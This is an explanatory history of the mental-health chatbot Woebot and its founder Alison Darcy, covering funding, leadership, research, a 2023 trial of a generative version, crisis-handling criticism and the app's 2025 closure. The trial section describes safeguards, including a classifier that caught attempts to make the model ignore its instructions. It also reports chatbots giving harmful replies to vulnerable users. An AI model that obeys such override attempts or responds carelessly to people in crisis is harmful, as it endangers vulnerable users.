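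Woebot initially charged users after a two-week trial. Prices started at $12 a week in July 2017, and the Los Angeles Times reported a price of $39 a month in August. By the time the company released a separate iPhone app on 25 January 2018, it was describing Woebot as free. The app let people use Woebot without Facebook, and Woebot Labs (2018) presented the app as a way to make the service more accessible. The company planned an Android version for March.

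### Andrew Ng becomes chairman and investor

Ng was involved well before he had a formal role. Darcy told AI Fund that she and Ng came up with many ideas together, talked to potential users and then built prototypes. In July 2017 she called him "a great mentor" and compared her aims to his at Coursera.

The company announced Ng as chairman of its board on 18 October 2017. He told VentureBeat that he would serve on the board and support the company's work, but would not work there full-time (*Woebot names AI pioneer Andrew Ng as chairman to work on*, 2017). He had left Baidu earlier that year and was still finishing a series of deep learning courses for Coursera.

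Ng's reasons for backing Woebot were close to Darcy's. He told MIT Technology Review that digital mental health care "checks all the boxes" because of the need for it and what AI could contribute. He thought a chatbot with even "a little bit of the insight and empathy" of a real therapist could help millions of people. Ng was known for his work in machine learning, which played only a small part in the 2017 Woebot, so he was backing the company largely for what it might build later.

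He invested through AI Fund, which he had just launched. On 1 March 2018 Woebot Labs announced an $8 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. New Enterprise Associates, a large venture capital firm, led the round and AI Fund took part. In Woebot Labs' *Woebot Secures $8 Million in Funding to Increase Access to Mental Health* (2018), Ng said he was "thrilled" that Woebot was among the fund's first investments. He was by then chairman of Woebot and, through the fund, an investor, so his praise was not neutral.

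The company said it would spend the money on its AI technology and on reaching more people. Darcy told VentureBeat (*Woebot raises 8 million for its AI therapist*, 2018) that it was also considering techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, which is related to CBT but puts more emphasis on tolerating and managing strong emotions. The company had no immediate plans to add other languages, although some users were already running Woebot's replies through translation software.

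Woebot was receiving more than two million messages a week, from over 130 countries, and the company reported growth of 50% a month over the previous quarter. Much of this growth was probably a recovery from a sharp drop after the launch. Woebot had received more than eight million messages in its first five weeks, or about 1.6 million a week, but if the 50% refers to messages, the weekly total must have been only about 600,000 at the start of the quarter. The new app and the end of the subscription charge may have helped use recover.

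## Running Woebot Health: executive roles, public recognition and the app's closure

Darcy led Woebot Labs as founder and chief executive in its first years. She then stepped down as chief executive and returned to the role at least three years later, shortly before the company closed its app.

### From chief executive to president and back

Michael Evers joined the company, by then called Woebot Health, in March 2020. In an October 2020 announcement, the company named Evers as CEO and Darcy as founder and president. Later hires show how they divided the work. The company said in August 2022 that its head of regulatory science reported to Darcy, and it said the chief financial officer who joined in 2023 reported to Evers. The company gave no reason for the change in its October 2020 announcement, but it may have made it because it was raising large sums, a stage at which scientists' start-ups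 commonly adopt this arrangement.

The date of Darcy's return is less certain. A 2024 conference biography still listed her as "Founder & President", but by April 2025 she was signing an email to KQED as founder and CEO. The company's website has posts about many other appointments, but apparently none about this one. The company announced the app's closure that month, so Darcy may have come back to lead a much smaller business, but only the timing suggests this.

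Andrew Ng became chairman in 2017, but in June 2026 Woebot Health's leadership page listed him as a board member and named no chair. The other two outside members, John Harris of JAZZ Venture Partners and Carmen Chang of New Enterprise Associates, also came from venture capital firms.

### Investors and customers

After the $8 million round of 2018, the company raised a $90 million Series B in 2021 and then $9.5 million from Leaps by Bayer, the German drug company's investment arm, according to Woebot Health's list of announcements. These rounds add up to $107.5 million, but published totals range from $114 million to $124 million, so there was probably some smaller investment as well.

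Individuals used the app for free, so the income had to come from organisations. *Woebot Health*, a profile from the health industry conference HLTH, describes Copilot, a subscription product that offered Woebot to insurers and health systems. Customers included Virtua Health in New Jersey and Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., offered Woebot to its employees and residents.

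Darcy told Schweizer Monat, a Swiss magazine, that this was partly a matter of principle. Companies in the "attention economy" make money by keeping people in an app as long as possible. Woebot Health instead charged healthcare providers, who gave the app to patients for free. Charging providers removes one reason to make a chatbot hard to stop using, although a company selling to hospitals still needs to show them that patients use it.

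The company also promised in Woebot's App Store listing never to sell personal data or share it with advertisers. KQED reported that the company went further on its website, claiming that Woebot never stored user data. That cannot be literally true, because users could download their old conversations until the day the app closed, and the company published research on data from tens of thousands of users.

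### A breakthrough designation, but no approval

Woebot Health also wanted to sell regulated treatments. In 2021 the FDA granted Breakthrough Device Designation to WB001, a version of Woebot for postpartum depression. This status is for devices that may treat a serious condition more effectively than existing options. The developer gets more contact with FDA staff during development and prioritized review of its application. The designation is not approval, and the developer must still show that the device is safe and effective.

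WB001 was still investigational in August 2022. The company later enrolled the first patient in a pivotal trial, meant to provide the main evidence for an FDA decision, but there is no sign that the agency ever authorised WB001. The ordinary version was not authorised either. Woebot Health's *Provider Woebot For Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) told patients that the FDA had not evaluated it and that it did not replace clinical care.

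### Did people bond with Woebot?

Critics of automated therapy argued that software could not form the relationship that helps therapy work. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, using a standard questionnaire on the "working alliance" between therapist and patient, which covers agreement on goals and tasks, and the personal bond. The researchers replaced "therapist" with "Woebot", so users rated statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" from 1 to 5.

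The company invited 177,212 adults who registered during two periods in 2019 and 2020. About one in five (36,070) completed the questionnaire and a short depression screen within five days of first using the app. Their average bond score was 3.8. Earlier studies had found averages of 4.0 in individual CBT and 3.8 in group CBT after two to eight weeks of treatment. People with severe depressive symptoms reported nearly as strong a bond as everyone else.

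The study shows that many people who kept using Woebot for a few days felt liked and respected by it. The claim of "human-level bonds" goes further than this evidence. The researchers compared their users with patients from other studies, who had different problems and answered at a later stage, without testing the differences statistically. The analysis omits four-fifths of those eligible, and people who disliked Woebot were probably less likely to answer its questions. Darcy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct comparison group and that the app's developers ran the study.

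The individual answers were also more mixed than the headline result. Users gave "Woebot and I respect each other" an average of 4.2, but only 2.5 to the statement that they were clearer about how they might change. The study did not track whether users with stronger bonds got better. Darcy was more modest in 2024, writing for Woebot Health that the relationship was "not at the level of human connection" but might form faster because the user was talking to an AI.

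### Darcy's case against generative AI, and her test of it

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made Woebot's scripted replies look old-fashioned. In a 2023 post for Woebot Health, Darcy argued that large language models were impressive but not yet ready for mental healthcare. Clinicians reviewed Woebot's replies in advance but could not do the same for a language model's, and such models sometimes present false information as fact. She also worried about their effect on vulnerable people. Some models had told users that they were bad people, which could confirm what a depressed person already feared, and others had flirted with users or declared love for them.

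More broadly, Darcy wanted developers to train systems for clinical improvement and regulators to check the results. She wrote that a system trained to hold people's attention may learn to do things that are bad for them, as had happened with social media.

Darcy did not want to avoid the technology altogether. That summer the company registered a trial comparing a generative version of Woebot with the scripted one. Aguilar (2023) described the approach as cautious in *Woebot's LLM experiment, FDA panel shoots down Medtronic*. Campellone, Flom and colleagues published the results in May 2025 in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. Darcy was the last of the 15 authors.

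The researchers randomly assigned 160 adults to one of the two versions for two weeks in October and November 2023. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew who had which version. The generative version used OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and it placed several checks between the user and the model:

- A classifier looked for messages suggesting that users might harm themselves or others. These messages never went to the language model.
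- A second classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions.
- The instructions sent with each message told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
- Software checked the format of each reply and looked for banned words before the user saw it.

The main results were:

| Measure | Generative | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
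| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems correctly understood, according to users | 98% | 69% |
| Messages exchanged per person | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at understanding people, but they did not like it more than the scripted one. About two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so most users of the scripted version were mistaken. In her 2024 post, Darcy suggested that users forgive a misunderstanding if the chatbot checks with them, as Woebot did. She also reported that symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them, though the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

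Darcy concluded that language models would probably help with engagement and with choosing the right exercise for each person, but would add little to the exercises themselves. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. Both versions had only a few features, and two weeks may be too short for better understanding to matter. Campellone and colleagues suggested that the lower number of messages could mean the generative version was more efficient. The lower number could also mean that users found that version less engaging.

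Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the preset safety rules. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700, which matters for an app that exchanges millions of messages. The rules were fairly narrow. When someone wrote only that they were "hungover", the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this undesirable but passed it. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal plans or a suicide attempt in the previous year, who are among the people a bad reply could hurt most. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed all of its authors.

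Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist, objected to the whole approach when the company announced the trial. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, she called user satisfaction "a fairly meaningless metric" for whether a treatment works. She was right that the trial could not show whether the treatment worked, but the researchers mainly wanted to know whether they could add generative AI without making Woebot unsafe or unpleasant to use.

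Woebot Health remained cautious about language models. According to its AI principles, the company mostly used them to sort users' messages into categories, then responded with replies written by people.

### How Woebot handled crises

The most serious criticism of the scripted Woebot concerned messages about abuse and suicide. In 2018 the BBC tested Woebot and another chatbot, Wysa, by posing as a child. HerFamily reported that neither responded appropriately when a supposed 12-year-old said they were being sexually abused. When the tester described vomiting to lose weight, one of the chatbots replied "Sounds like a lot going on!" According to *Safety*, an online guide to mental health technology, neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, and England's Children's Commissioner said the chatbots were not "fit for purpose" for children and young people. BBC Science Focus'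 *Rise of the therapy chatbots* later reported that the developers had addressed the problem.

Lilly Payne, a Woebot user who has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), was afraid that she might one day think about taking her own life, although she did not want to die. When she typed the word "suicide", Woebot treated her as someone in immediate danger and offered crisis resources. She told KQED that the response could have made things worse if she had not already been through therapy.

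Darcy replied that Woebot was not intended for people with OCD and "is not appropriately used as a crisis service". The company had told users the same, but its software still offered helpline numbers when it detected worrying language.

The two cases call for opposite changes, since a more sensitive detector misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms. In the 2023 trial, the detector flagged at least one message from nearly a fifth of the participants within two weeks. Its developers had defined worrying language as language that showed clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action to do so. Because the trial had screened out people at high risk of suicide, many of these flags were probably false alarms. Offering a list of phone numbers is a reasonable response to an uncertain alarm, because it is only a small inconvenience for most people.

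Darcy's reply describes the product fairly but doesn't fully answer the criticism. In April 2025 she said that 75 to 80% of conversations were outside clinic hours and that the longest were between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., Good Good Good reported. A service that people use at those hours will receive messages from people in crisis, whatever its terms of use, so it should be judged partly on how it responds to them.

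### Awards and public appearances

Darcy received most of her public recognition between 2023 and 2025. *Time* magazine named her to its first TIME100 AI list in 2023, according to her American Academy of Arts and Sciences biography. The magazine's editors choose people for their influence in the field, so her inclusion does not show whether Woebot worked. The same year, UCD gave her its Alumni Award in Social Sciences for her career since studying there.

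According to its App Store listing, Woebot itself also won two awards from MedTech Breakthrough, an industry awards programme: best overall mental health solution in 2023 and an innovation award in 2024. The listing also mentions *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, which featured Woebot in a 2024 report on mental health chatbots.

In April 2025 Darcy spoke with the author and podcaster Kelly Corrigan at the TED conference in Vancouver. They discussed what people should demand from "ethically designed, psychological AIs", according to TEDxTallinn's *The mental health AI chatbot made for real life*. Darcy compared Woebot to a machine that fires tennis balls at players so they can practise and "get better at the game with another human". She wanted people to use it to develop their own skills rather than depend on it.

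### The closure

Less than three weeks after the conference, HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company had told users by email that it would retire the app on 30 June. Users could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July.

Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, as she told Mario Aguilar of STAT, a health and medicine news site (*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Those requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Generative AI brought another problem because the FDA had not told developers how to test products based on large language models, so a company could pay for an expensive trial without knowing whether the agency would accept the method.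 In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

This account is plausible, but the FDA did not force Woebot off the market. The company had offered the app without authorisation for eight years. Authorisation would have let it market Woebot as a treatment for a particular illness, which would have made it easier to persuade insurers to pay. The problem was therefore commercial as well as regulatory, as Aguilar also suggested. The company had raised more than $100 million and signed up several health systems, but its business evidently could not support the free app. *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post that draws on STAT's article, adds that newer AI hastened the app's closure.

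The uncertainty about language models continued after Woebot closed. The FDA has since asked an advisory committee to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy device built on one, for a patient with major depression who refuses to see a therapist. In December 2025 the agency cleared a diabetes app in which the patient talks to a language model while fixed rules calculate the insulin dose. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the app as narrow in scope. Its design resembles Darcy's approach of letting a model handle part of a conversation within limits that people have set, but therapy has no equivalent of a dose that software can calculate.

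### Woebot Health after Woebot

Darcy kept the company going. In July 2025 Aguilar reported that nine people were working on a new product that would stay outside FDA oversight. This plan is in tension with Darcy's 2023 argument that regulation lets independent experts weigh a product's benefits against its harms. But she had also written that faster technology needed faster oversight, and by 2025 she thought the FDA had failed to keep up.

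Aguilar reported in STAT that Woebot Health had shut down its core product and that the team was building something new. According to an online software directory that cites the company, people can no longer create accounts or open old ones. Some websites describe the closure differently. IntuitionLabs, for example, reports that the company closed only its consumer app and "pivoted" to insurers, healthcare providers and employers, whose members can still use Woebot with an access code. However, the company had already been selling to health systems for some time before the closure.

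In June 2026 the company's website still listed Darcy as founder and CEO and invited visitors to join an "interest list". Its latest blog posts were from February 2025, four months before the app closed.
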